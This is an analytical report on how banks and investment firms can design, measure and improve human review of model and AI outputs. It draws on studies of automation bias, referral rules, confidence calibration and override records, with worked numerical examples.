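Regulators have dealt with mechanical reliance before. Until 2008, many financial rules used credit ratings from rating agencies to determine what firms could buy or how much capital they needed. Under typical rules, a bank that held $100 million of mortgage securities needed about $1.6 million of capital if the securities were rated AAA and $8 million if they were rated BBB. A banker who thought an AAA security was really a BBB would have had to hold five times as much capital as the rules required to act on that view.

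Moody's, one of the main rating agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government.

In October 2010, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, published principles for reducing reliance on credit ratings. It wanted authorities to remove ratings from their rules where they could, and banks and investors to make their own credit assessments. Firms could still use ratings as one input, provided they did not follow them mechanically.

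The United States went furthest in changing its rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings with another standard. For many purposes, bank regulators now treat a bond as investment grade if the risk of default is low and the holder can expect full payment on time, and a bank has to make that judgment itself.

Removing credit ratings from the regulations did not guarantee better judgment. A bank whose staff could not analyse mortgage securities before the change still could not analyse them afterwards. American regulators largely replaced ratings with a formula for setting the capital that banks hold against such securities, which removed the agencies' influence but gave banks another output to follow. Many private investment mandates and bond indices also continued to use ratings.

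Outside the United States, the international Basel standards still let banks base capital on ratings, but require them to examine the borrower as well. A bank must hold more capital if it finds more risk than the rating implies, but it can't hold less if it finds less risk. This protects against banks that understate the risk of their own loans, but it also means a bank's review can't correct for a rating that overstates the risk.

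### Whether reviewers can do what the rules assume

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they share an untested assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The research he reviewed suggested that people mostly cannot, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and their overrides often make its decisions worse.

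Green's second objection is that these policies can do harm as well as fail. Requiring human review makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the reviewer as a safeguard. They can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, even though she did not choose the algorithm or the time allowed for each case. He proposes that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively.

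Green wrote about governments, and his account of human ability is too pessimistic for some financial work. A reviewer who can phone a customer can get information that the algorithm lacks. But Green's demand for evidence applies even there, because a bank gains little from that ability if it gives reviewers no time to call.

In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or one that discriminated.

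The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Gender bias in their decisions was lower with the fair AI but didn't disappear, according to the Commission's own account (EU Policy Lab, 2025), and the professionals' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

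Discrimination is hard for a reviewer to detect partly because it is a pattern across many cases, and she sees them one at a time. Suppose an AI approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 equally qualified women. No single refusal of a woman proves discrimination, because the AI also refuses 40 of the men. Someone who compared approval rates across all 200 applicants would find the problem much sooner. If the reviewer reverses a fifth of the AI's decisions at random, she will approve about 56 men and 47 women. The gap shrinks from 15 points to nine, even though she hasn't detected the discrimination. A firm that looked only at the gap could mistake her random errors for effective oversight.

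More information about the AI doesn't reliably help people find its mistakes. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) tested whether members of the public could spot errors in credit decisions that an algorithm had assisted. Some errors came from incorrect data about the applicant and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic. Listing the data the algorithm had used made people worse at spotting incorrect data but better at challenging flawed logic. Trained loan officers might do better, so the result is only suggestive for professional review, but it gives regulators a reason to test explanations before requiring them.

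### The value of a responsible person

Defenders of human oversight can accept all this evidence and still want a person involved, because even a very accurate model can't take responsibility for its decisions or provide redress. A customer who is refused a loan has an interest in reaching someone who can explain the refusal, listen to an objection and change the decision. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* stresses that someone should bear responsibility when a system breaks the rules, and that the people it affects should have effective redress.

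This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but it doesn't settle who that should be. The reviewer who approves a model's output may have no power to change the model, the threshold or the number of cases in her queue, while the executive who chose them does. Britain already makes senior managers at financial firms personally accountable for the areas they run, which matches responsibility to power better than blaming the reviewer. Customers may also benefit more from a right to appeal to a trained employee than from having someone hurriedly approve every case.

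Oversight also costs money that a firm could spend on better review elsewhere. A reader's letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. The writer argues that a firm should ask which risk each human checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does. Those questions apply to any checkpoint, although one customer-service agent is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing alerts.

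### When only disagreement needs a reason

Rules on human review can weaken the judgment they are meant to protect if staff have to justify overriding a model but not agreeing with it. According to Mondaq, the draft of Singapore's guidelines expected human oversight to take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and to include documented interventions. A firm that logs only interventions has no record of the cases where staff accepted an output they should have challenged.

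Suppose a model makes 70 mistakes on 1,000 alerts. A reviewer overrides it 50 times, correcting 30 mistakes and introducing 20 new ones, which reduces the total to 60. The override log shows her 20 wrong overrides but not the 40 model mistakes she left alone. If she had deferred to the model every time, the bank would have had ten more mistakes, but the log would show none. A reviewer worried about blame therefore has a reason to defer, even when her overrides reduce the number of mistakes.

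Paperwork has the same effect even if nobody reads it. If each alert takes four minutes and each override needs another 12 minutes of writing, a reviewer who never overrides can finish 120 alerts in eight hours, while one who overrides ten times can finish 90. If her manager counts completed alerts, each override lowers her total by three.

Requiring a reason for every decision may not solve this. When a model drafts the reason for its own recommendation, the reviewer can agree with a click but has to write her own text to disagree. The file will then contain a reason for every decision, though she may have thought only about the ones she changed.

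Firms have good reasons to document overrides. Without a record, a loan officer could approve friends whom the model had rejected, or turn down qualified applicants because of their race. A reviewer who has to write down her reason may also realise that it is weak. The distortion comes from leaving agreements unexamined, and a firm can reduce it by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

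Close scrutiny of analysts' agreements with a model could lead them to rely on it too little. CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026), an opinion article, cites Kellogg School of Management research which found that professionals underuse AI when supervisors can see them using it, even if it makes them more accurate. If an analyst thinks her manager will treat each agreement as a sign that she isn't needed, she has a reason to change the model's $4.40 to $4.50 even when she has nothing to add.

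## Dividing the work between human and model

A firm that decides in advance which forecasts need its analysts' judgment can remove their temptation to change a forecast just to look useful. It can let the model decide alone, have a person decide after seeing the model's output, combine separate human and model judgments with a formula, or let the model settle some cases and refer the rest to a person. These arrangements differ mainly in who has to know where human judgment is better than the model's.

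### Four arrangements

When the model decides alone, it scores each case and the firm acts on the score. Nobody needs metaknowledge about individual cases, but the firm assumes people would add too little to be worth their time. If the model is right on 90% of names on a sanctions list, a bank would give up the 2.5 percentage points of accuracy that a reviewer who reads Arabic could add.

Most financial firms say that a person reads the model's score along with the file and then makes her own decision. This arrangement demands the most metaknowledge, because she has to judge in every case whether her view is better than the model's. People often do this badly. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people checked facts with an AI's advice and were right 66% of the time, while the AI was right 70%.

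A firm can also collect separate forecasts from the analyst and the model and combine them with a formula. If the model forecasts $4.40 and the analyst $5, a 23% weight on the analyst's forecast gives $4.54. The analyst needs no metaknowledge, because the firm works out the weight from past errors. She only has to give her honest view. But Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that people may exaggerate if they know their view will be combined with an AI's. In this example, an analyst who wants the firm to publish $4.80 could submit $6.14.

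*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn several parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. It proves that any such rule that never does worse than the least accurate party, in any setting, must essentially follow the same party every time. A bank therefore can't assume that a formula that worked elsewhere will work on its own alerts. It needs a record of how often its reviewers and its model are wrong about the same alerts.

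Doubt about the model's quality also reduces the gain a person can count on. Byun and Wilder show that a forecaster who knows exactly how an AI's errors relate to her own can benefit from any new information it provides. If she is unsure how good the AI is, her guaranteed gain depends on how far the AI's minimum usefulness exceeds the harm from errors they might share. Halving that margin cuts the guaranteed gain by three-quarters, because the gain depends on the square of the margin.

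Under a referral arrangement, the firm sorts cases before anyone reviews them. The reviewer no longer has to know when she is better than the model, but whoever writes the sorting rule has to know how often she and the model each make mistakes on each type of case. Results from Fügener and colleagues favor this arrangement, since their human-AI pairs beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which photographs to hand over. Referral also saves time. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that advising people on each decision does not work for very large volumes, because a person still has to make every decision.

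### When a case should go to a person

A firm should refer a case if:

cost of an error × (model's error rate − human's error rate) > cost of review

If an error costs $5,000 and a review costs $50, a review pays for itself only if the human's error rate is at least one percentage point lower than the model's. The table applies the rule to three types of payment that a bank might check.

| Type of payment | Model's error rate | Human's error rate | Net gain from each review |
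|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 0.5% | 3% | −$175 |
| Payments with an invoice on file | 8% | 5% | $100 |
| Cryptocurrency transfers | 6% | 9% | −$200 |

Only the payments with invoices should go to a human reviewer. She makes fewer errors on them than the model because she can read the invoice and the model can't. The model is also fairly unreliable on cryptocurrency transfers, but the reviewer is worse because she can't trace money through hundreds of accounts. The model's uncertainty is therefore a reason to refer a case only when the reviewer is better at judging it.

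Many firms would refer both difficult types, which could cancel out everything they gain. Suppose the bank has 7,000 salary payments, 2,000 payments with invoices and 1,000 cryptocurrency transfers.

| What the bank refers | Errors | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 255 | $1,275,000 |
| Payments with invoices | 195 | $1,075,000 |
| Payments with invoices and cryptocurrency transfers | 225 | $1,275,000 |
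| Everything | 400 | $2,500,000 |

Referring the payments with invoices saves $200,000. If the bank also refers the cryptocurrency transfers, it loses the whole saving, even though it still makes fewer errors in total than the model.

A bank reviewing alerts should estimate the losses from missed crimes and wasted investigations separately, because some errors cost more than others. It should refer an alert to a human reviewer when having her decide it instead of the model would reduce the total expected loss by more than her time costs. The bank should also measure her error rate under the conditions she will work in, since a rate measured when she had 15 minutes per case is a poor guide to how she will do with four.

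### Estimating the error rates

Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for algorithms that choose which cases to hand over to a person. Byun and Wilder cite early examples by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). These algorithms need past cases for which the firm knows the model's output, a person's decision and the right answer.

One approach trains two more models on these cases. The first uses the details of a case to predict the chance that the original model is wrong, and the second uses them to predict the chance that a person is wrong. The referral rule then uses both predictions. For example, the second model may learn that reviewers do well when the file contains an invoice and badly when the money has passed through many accounts.

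Another approach is to train a single model that can answer "close", "escalate" or "refer". If it answers "close" or "escalate", the training penalty is based on its own error. If it answers "refer", the penalty is based on the person's error plus the cost of review. Training can then focus on the cases the model will decide, because better accuracy on the cases it refers does not reduce the penalty.

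Staff time is limited, so a system also has to choose among the cases worth referring. Suppose reviewing a payment takes five minutes and saves a net $100, while reviewing a loan application takes 30 minutes and saves a net $300. With enough staff, the bank should refer both. When staff are short, payments come first because they save $20 a minute and loan applications save $10. The system can rank cases by savings per minute and refer them in that order until the team's hours are full. If it has error rates for each reviewer, it can also send Arabic names to the reviewer who reads Arabic.

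To show that reviewers' 5% error rate is really lower than the model's 8%, a bank would need about 1,060 payments decided by reviewers and another 1,060 decided by the model. Few reviewers have decided that many payments, so the bank will usually have to pool several reviewers' records. For closed alerts, it may not know the right answers.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, take a more cautious approach that needs only expert checks of the AI's answers. In the systems they study, one AI program answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first program tries again, up to a set number of attempts. The firm must set the minimum score for an answer to go out without human review.

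The score alone is unreliable because the checking program may approve a figure from the wrong year of a company's accounts. With more attempts, more answers pass, but the additional ones may be worse. Experts mark a trial batch of the answers that passed, and a statistical test identifies the combinations of score and number of attempts that keep the error rate convincingly below the firm's limit. The firm uses the combination that lets the model answer the most questions and sends the rest to experts.

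Cho and Sun tested this on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. As experts marked more answers, the share of questions the AI could answer alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with errors in about 1.2% of the answers it released. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or covered at most 1.3% of questions.

The more rules the firm tries, the more answers it has to check. To be 95% confident that one rule's error rate is below 5%, the firm needs 59 marked answers with no mistakes. If it compares ten possible scores, Cho and Sun's correction for multiple tests can raise that to 125 for a single score. These results hold only while the AI programs and the questions stay the same, so the firm has to mark a new batch after an update to either program.

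### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues tested referral in an experiment on fact-checking. Members of the American public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability for every statement, so the researchers could measure human accuracy at each level of AI confidence.

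When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been right half the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. The researchers concluded that people should decide the statements the AI rated between 33% and 69%, which made up 45.5% of a sample of 5,000, and the AI should decide the rest.

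In the second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements under several arrangements. The average human time covers all statements, including those nobody reviewed.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
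| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people don't see its probability for the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Referral was more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Hiding the AI's probability made no detectable difference to accuracy, though people who couldn't see it still learned that 57% of the statements they received were true.

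The researchers also calculated how accurate a formula could be if it combined the AI's probabilities with people's own. It would have been right on 75.3% of statements, only slightly more than under referral, and people would have had to judge every statement. But these people had already seen the AI's probability, so the result doesn't show how accurate a formula could be with independent judgments.

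A firm can't work out how people will perform in one arrangement from how they perform in another. Results from people who worked without the AI would have predicted 61% accuracy on statements the AI rated as likely false and 74% on those it rated as likely true. People who knew the AI's rating were right on 73% and 78%. Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier referral methods for ignoring such changes in beliefs and effort.

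These participants were amateurs, but an experiment with radiologists led to similar advice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the study's conclusion that, unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions better, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. The reasons seem to differ, since Agarwal and colleagues found that the amateurs trusted their own evidence too much, whereas the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

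Human review may add very little when the model is much better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right on 86.4% of statements by itself with web access. They predict that the best policy would refer 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's output, they predict accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Both predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

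At those rates, people would have to review about 35 statements to prevent one error. That is worthwhile if a review costs $50 and an error costs $5,000, but not if an error costs $1,000. At $1,000, people would have to be five percentage points more accurate than the model to justify a referral. They are only slightly more accurate on most of the referred statements, so the right share for human review would be close to zero. That share could be even smaller, because when the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

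### What the person should see, and when

Where people still make decisions with a model's output in front of them, a firm can try to improve those decisions by having them record their own views first. An analyst who has written down $5 can't later mistake a forecast of $4.60 for her independent opinion. Experiments by Agudo, Cabitza and their colleagues gave conflicting results on whether this improves accuracy. The person has to make a full judgment on every case, so the measure makes most sense where she often has private information or where her separate view is an input to a formula.

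Showing the model's confidence can help if that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 alerts. If its confidence is 90% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer who is right 80% of the time does best by accepting every answer. Now suppose its confidence is 97% on 80 alerts and 62% on the other 20, and it is right at those rates. If the reviewer decides the 20 herself and is still right on 80% of them, about 94 of the 100 decisions will be correct.

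Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "metacognitive sensitivity". They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence is useless for telling them apart at 0.5 and perfect at 1. They asked 110 people which of four colours was most common in a moving field of dots. Participants answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five AI assistants, and could change their answers.

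| Assistant's accuracy | Sensitivity of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People whose assistants were the most sensitive, meaning that their confidence best indicated when they were right, did much better than either could alone. An assistant that was right only 55% of the time helped people reach 78% accuracy, because they could tell from its confidence when to believe it. A firm choosing between two models for its reviewers might therefore prefer the less accurate one if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. Accuracy matters more for a model that works alone and answers every case.

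The experimental conditions were unusually favourable because people learned the right answer after every question and the researchers designed the assistants' confidence scores. Real models vary widely in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence in its earnings forecasts did not systematically fall when its accuracy did. A firm therefore has to test a model's confidence against the firm's own outcomes. Rescaling can often correct confidence that is too high overall, but it doesn't help if wrong answers get higher scores than right ones.

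The confidence display can be simple. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw one of just three probabilities, standing for likely false, uncertain and likely true, did as well as those who saw the exact figure (72.5% against 72.3%). A drawback of showing confidence is that people work less when it is high. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated it as uncertain. Similarly, a reviewer who sees "99% safe to close" may give the file very little attention.

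Explanations have a weaker record. They made the online retailer's fraud analysts more confident and slower, but no more accurate. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Seeing the AI's estimate alone reduced their average error by 6.0 percentage points. Adding a standard explanation of how each feature of the house affected the AI's estimate made almost no difference (5.9 points). The reduction was 6.9 points when the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked.

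Guo and colleagues had created this advantage by disguising two of the features so that people couldn't interpret them. With another AI that lacked those two features, the highlights came with a reduction of only 5.3 points, below the average for that AI. A bank's explanations should therefore tell the reviewer something new. An explanation that only lists reasons she already knows takes up her time and may make her too confident.

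A reviewer could get more from a tool that looks for what the model missed, such as COMPLLLM. During training, Guo and colleagues rewarded it for returning an empty list when it had nothing to add, and gave no reward for facts that weren't in the document. The tool improved people's decisions in a content moderation test. To train a similar tool, a bank would need many past cases with known outcomes, but it seldom knows the outcomes of closed alerts.

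The case for forced pauses is more indirect. Cao and colleagues found that people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time for the final decision, so making them wait might encourage more thought. But a reviewer can spend the pause just looking at the recommended answer. A 30-second pause on each of 8,000 alerts adds up to about 67 hours, so a bank should limit pauses to alerts where wrongly accepting the output would be expensive.

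Evidence that writing down a reason makes an override more accurate is hard to find. The main benefit is that the firm can check the reason later, if the override form prompts people for a fact that someone can verify. "What information do you have that the model lacks, and how did you get it?" does this better than "Why do you disagree?", which invites a general opinion. The form should be short, because people may defer to the model to avoid filling it in.

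Limits on workload have somewhat better support, since after FactSet launched its AI tool, forecasts became less accurate mainly among the busiest analysts. A firm can give people more time by hiring more of them or accepting fewer reviews, but referral is usually cheaper because it removes the cases where they add least.

### An equity research team

Suppose five analysts cover 75 companies, and their firm has tested their past forecasts against its model's. For 50 large companies that publish a lot of information, the analysts' forecasts add nothing to the model's. The other 25 are mostly small, in distress or dependent on research. The analysts talk to these companies' suppliers and lenders, and their record supports giving their forecasts a 23% weight.

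Analysts should do almost none of the forecasting for the 50 large companies. The firm should publish the model's forecasts unless an analyst learns of an event missing from the model's data, such as a takeover or a factory fire. If an independent forecast takes four hours, using the model's instead frees 200 hours a quarter, or 40 for each analyst. The analysts still meet managers, explain the forecasts to clients and learn enough about the model to vouch for its figures.

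For the other 25 companies, the work could go in this order:

1. A language model extracts figures from the company's filings. Answers that pass a tested release rule go straight to the analyst, and a colleague checks the rest.
2. The analyst writes down her own forecast and the main facts behind it, without seeing the model's forecast.
3. She sees the model's forecast and a list of the data it used.
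4. She identifies any fact that the model lacks and estimates its effect on earnings.
5. The firm corrects the model's forecast for that fact, and a formula combines the result with her forecast.

Suppose the analyst expects $5 a share, the model forecasts $4.40, and 50 cents of the difference comes from the supplier's large new order, which isn't in the model's data. If she has confirmed the order and the firm's compliance staff have cleared the information for use, the firm should add the full 50 cents to the model's forecast, making it $4.90. The remaining 10 cents reflects her general judgment, so the formula adds 23% of that, bringing the forecast to about $4.92. If she can't confirm the order, the formula applies to the whole 60 cents, and the forecast is about $4.54.

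This procedure keeps the firm from giving a known fact only 23% of the weight it deserves. The 23% came from whole disagreements, though, so the firm should eventually estimate a separate weight for the disagreement that remains after such corrections. It should also pool the results across analysts, because with 25 companies the team makes 100 forecasts a year, while a single analyst makes 20.

To justify an override, the analyst needs a dated fact from a source she can name, evidence that the model doesn't already use that fact, and an estimate of its effect. A good impression of the managers doesn't justify an override, but it can still affect the published figure as part of her own forecast, where it gets the same weight as the rest of her judgment.

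### An alert-review team

In the earlier bank example, the model recommends closing 8,000 of 10,000 alerts, including 20 suspicious ones. The reviewer catches half of those 20 and wrongly escalates 2% of the rest. She again spends four minutes on each alert, an investigation takes two hours, and a missed case does as much harm as 50 wasted investigations.

Now suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 files contain invoices, letters or other documents that the model can't read, and the bank estimates that 17 of the 20 missed cases are among those 2,000 files. The table gives every gain and loss as a number of investigations.

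| Alerts the model would close | Benefit of cases caught | Needless escalations | Reading time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with documents | 425 | 40 | 67 | 318 |
| 6,000 without documents | 75 | 120 | 200 | −245 |
| All 8,000 | 500 | 160 | 267 | 73 |

The bank gains more than four times as much if its reviewers read only the alerts with documents. Where the law allows, it should let the model close the other 6,000, except for a small random sample that people examine as a check. The bank will then miss about three suspicious cases, compared with one or two if reviewers read all 6,000.

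The reviewers then have 4,000 alerts to read instead of 10,000, including the 2,000 that the model recommends escalating. In the same total hours, they can spend ten minutes on each alert instead of four, which is enough time to open an invoice and look up the supplier, and often to phone the customer.

For an alert with documents, the reviewer should first see the payments and the customer's file without the model's score or recommendation. She needs to know that fewer than 1% of the alerts in this queue are suspicious, or she may escalate far too many. She records whether she would close or escalate the alert before she sees the score and the facts behind it. Those facts let her check whether the score already reflects her concern.

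The threshold for investigating is only about 2%, so a specific suspicion is enough for her to escalate an alert the model would close. For example, if the invoice comes from a supplier founded last week, she can note that in one line and escalate the case.

To close an alert that the model would escalate, she has to be about 98% sure it is innocent. A solicitor's letter showing that a $40,000 payment was a house deposit would justify closing it, once she has checked that the solicitor exists and that the letter covers the whole amount. A plausible explanation over the phone would not be enough to make her that sure.

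The bank has time to get a second opinion on these closures. If reviewers close 910 of the alerts, a colleague who spends four minutes on each, without seeing the first reviewer's reasons, needs about 61 hours, or about as long as 30 investigations take. The second check is therefore worth the time if it stops the bank from wrongly closing a single suspicious alert.

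## Measuring human added value and keeping the skill behind it

The plans for the research team and the alert reviewers depend on estimates, such as the 23% weight on the analysts' forecasts and the 17 missed cases among the alerts with documents. No analyst or reviewer could work out these figures from her own experience, but her employer can, because it sees many people's decisions and can pay someone to find out what happened in cases she never hears about again. An analyst whose overrides succeed 53% of the time would take decades to make the roughly 2,200 needed to show she has an edge. Fifty analysts with the same edge would make that many in about nine months, but the pooled result would only describe their average, and they would need longer if their overrides weren't independent.

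### What to record

A firm needs five facts about each case.

| Record | What the firm can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The person's view before seeing the output | Whether she gave up a correct answer or never had one |
| The model's output and version | What would have happened without her |
| The final decision | Whether she and the model together did better than the output alone |
| The reason for any override | Which kinds of knowledge improve on the model |
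| The outcome | Who was right |

A person's added value is the accuracy of her final decisions minus the accuracy of the model's outputs. Subtracting the accuracy of her first views instead shows how much the model helped her. A firm that reports only the second figure could show a large benefit from AI even if its staff add nothing to the model's outputs.

Suppose a sanctions reviewer who is right on 80% of names works with a model that is right on 90%. She checks 1,000 names, and passports later show whether each one was a true match.

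| Who was right at first | Names | What she finally decides | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | Keeps the shared answer | 720 |
| Only the model | 180 | Adopts the model's answer on 150 | 150 |
| Only the reviewer | 80 | Keeps her own answer on 30 | 30 |
| Neither | 20 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

She makes 900 correct decisions, as many as the model would have made alone, so her added value is zero. A manager who knew only that might take her off the work. But she corrected 30 of the model's errors, wrongly overrode it 30 times, and dropped 50 correct first answers in favor of the model's wrong ones. If most of those 50 cases involve Arabic names, the bank can send her such names without showing her the model's output. Without a record of her first answers, the bank would see only that she left 70 model errors uncorrected, and it couldn't separate the 50 where she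 had been right at first from the 20 where she had also been wrong.

Recording first views takes time, so a bank could ask for them on a random tenth of cases.

FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a blog series from a company that sells credit-scoring software, advises lenders to give every override a reason code and to avoid vague codes such as "miscellaneous". A firm can use codes such as "document the model lacks" or "wrong data in the file" to group similar overrides by different people and see which ones improve on the model.

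### Scoring overrides

The simplest evaluation compares each override with the output it replaced. Some banks already have to do this. Rule CA-5.8.39 in the Bahraini central bank's rulebook, dated April 2008, requires banks to identify overrides of their credit ratings and separately track how those overrides perform.

An analyst can make this comparison for every earnings forecast, but a lender can make it only for the loans it grants. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, uses the term "high side override" for rejecting an applicant whom the model would have accepted. The lender never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. It has the same problem when a reviewer closes an alert that the model would have escalated.

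A good score also doesn't mean someone should override more often. People tend to override when they feel most sure, so they may have had less to add in the cases they left alone.

Override rates are easier to collect, but on their own they don't show whether reviewers add value. If two reviewers each override a model 50 times in 1,000 cases, one may be correcting 50 errors and the other spoiling 50 correct outputs. A rate near zero could mean either that the model is good or that reviewers are inattentive. A sudden change in the rate is still a useful warning if neither the model nor the mix of cases has changed.

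### Withholding the output at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes an experiment in which the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation in a randomly chosen share of cases and decides the rest without it. The people affected by the decisions don't know which group they are in, so the recommendation can affect outcomes only through the human decision. A firm can use this design even where the law requires a person to decide every case.

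The random split helps to overcome selective feedback. Suppose a bank divides 10,000 alerts into two halves:

| | With the output | Without the output |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Escalated | 600 | 700 |
| Escalated and real | 80 | 65 |
| Real cases missed | Unknown | Unknown |

The bank doesn't know how many real cases either half contains, but a random split should give both about the same number. Reviewers who saw the output therefore missed about 15 fewer real cases and wasted 115 fewer investigations. A gap of 15 missed cases would arise by chance about one time in five, so the bank would need several such batches to be confident about the difference in missed cases.

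This experiment measures what the model adds to the reviewers' work. To measure what the reviewers add, the bank also has to know how the model would have done alone. Suppose that in the half with the model's output, reviewers closed 460 alerts that the model would have escalated. Nobody investigated these alerts, so anywhere from none to all 460 could be real cases that the model alone would have caught. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* derives limits of this kind for an AI acting alone. The bank can narrow the range by investigating a random sample. If a sample of 100 included three real cases, the best estimate for all 460 would be about 14.

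Withholding the model's output need not harm customers. Once the reviewer has recorded her decision, the bank can compare it with the output and look again at any serious disagreement before acting. But people may work harder when they know they have no model to fall back on, so their unaided results may overstate what they contribute on an ordinary day.

Firms can use the same method to test a warning, an explanation or a forced pause. They have good reason to do so, because in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, measures meant to help people rely on AI appropriately had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

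### Checking closed alerts

A bank can also ask a second person to review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first decision or the model's recommendation. A clean result is less reassuring than it looks. If a share q of closed alerts are missed cases, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is about:

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the bank checks 500 of the 8,000 alerts that the model recommended closing and finds no missed cases. The chance of a clean sample of this size falls to 5% when the miss rate q is about 0.6%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 0.6%, which still allows up to 48 missed cases. If there are 20, as in the earlier example, the sample will contain none of them about 29% of the time. The exact figures, which account for no alert being checked twice, are 46 cases and 27%.

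To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the bank would have to check about 1,100 alerts.

All this assumes that the second reviewer recognises every missed case she reviews. If she recognises only half, then more than half the time she will find none, and a clean sample of 500 will be consistent with up to about 96 misses. Full investigations are more reliable, but 500 of them at two hours each would take 1,000 hours. A faster approach is to spend ten minutes on each alert, or about 83 hours in all, and fully investigate only those where the two reviewers disagree or the second has doubts. This approach will still miss cases that both reviewers misjudge.

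Pooling results across staff and over time makes the estimate more precise. Suppose ten reviewers close 800 alerts each month and the bank checks 50 from each person. If the bank finds no misses in one reviewer's sample, her miss rate could still be almost 6%, or about 47 of her 800 alerts. But if the ten reviewers together miss 20 cases every month, a year of samples should find about 15 of them, which would put the monthly number of misses between roughly 11 and 33. One reviewer could still be responsible for most of those misses without the pooled figure showing it.

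The bank can also check more of the alerts where it expects mistakes. In the earlier example, 17 of the 20 missed cases were among 2,000 alerts with documents the model couldn't read.

| How the bank chooses 500 alerts | Missed cases it should find | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 8,000 | 1.25 | 27% |
| 400 with documents and 100 without | 3.45 | 2% |
| All 500 from those with documents | 4.25 | Under 1% |

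Checking only alerts with documents finds the most missed cases but gives no information about the other 6,000. With the 400-and-100 split, each missed case found among the alerts with documents represents five, because the bank checked one in five of them, and each one found among the other 6,000 represents 60. Three misses in the first group and none in the second would give an estimate of 15 missed cases overall. But a clean sample of only 100 can't rule out almost 180 misses among the 6,000, so a bank that is unsure where its model fails should check more of those alerts.

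### Planting cases with known answers

Real missed cases are so rare that a bank would have to examine 40,000 alerts of this kind to collect 100. It could instead plant in the queue 100 old cases of real crime that the model had recommended closing. If reviewers catch 60, the bank can be 95% confident that they would catch between about 50% and 70% of such cases. It should also plant crimes that the model correctly escalated, to measure how often reviewers wrongly close them, and innocent cases, to detect reviewers who escalate everything.

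Planted cases can only test for crimes that somebody has already recognised. Adding them can also change how reviewers work. If a bank adds 100 real crimes to 8,000 alerts that already contain 20, the share of crimes rises from 0.25% to about 1.5%, and reviewers who notice may become more suspicious than usual. The bank can reduce this problem by spreading the planted cases over many months.

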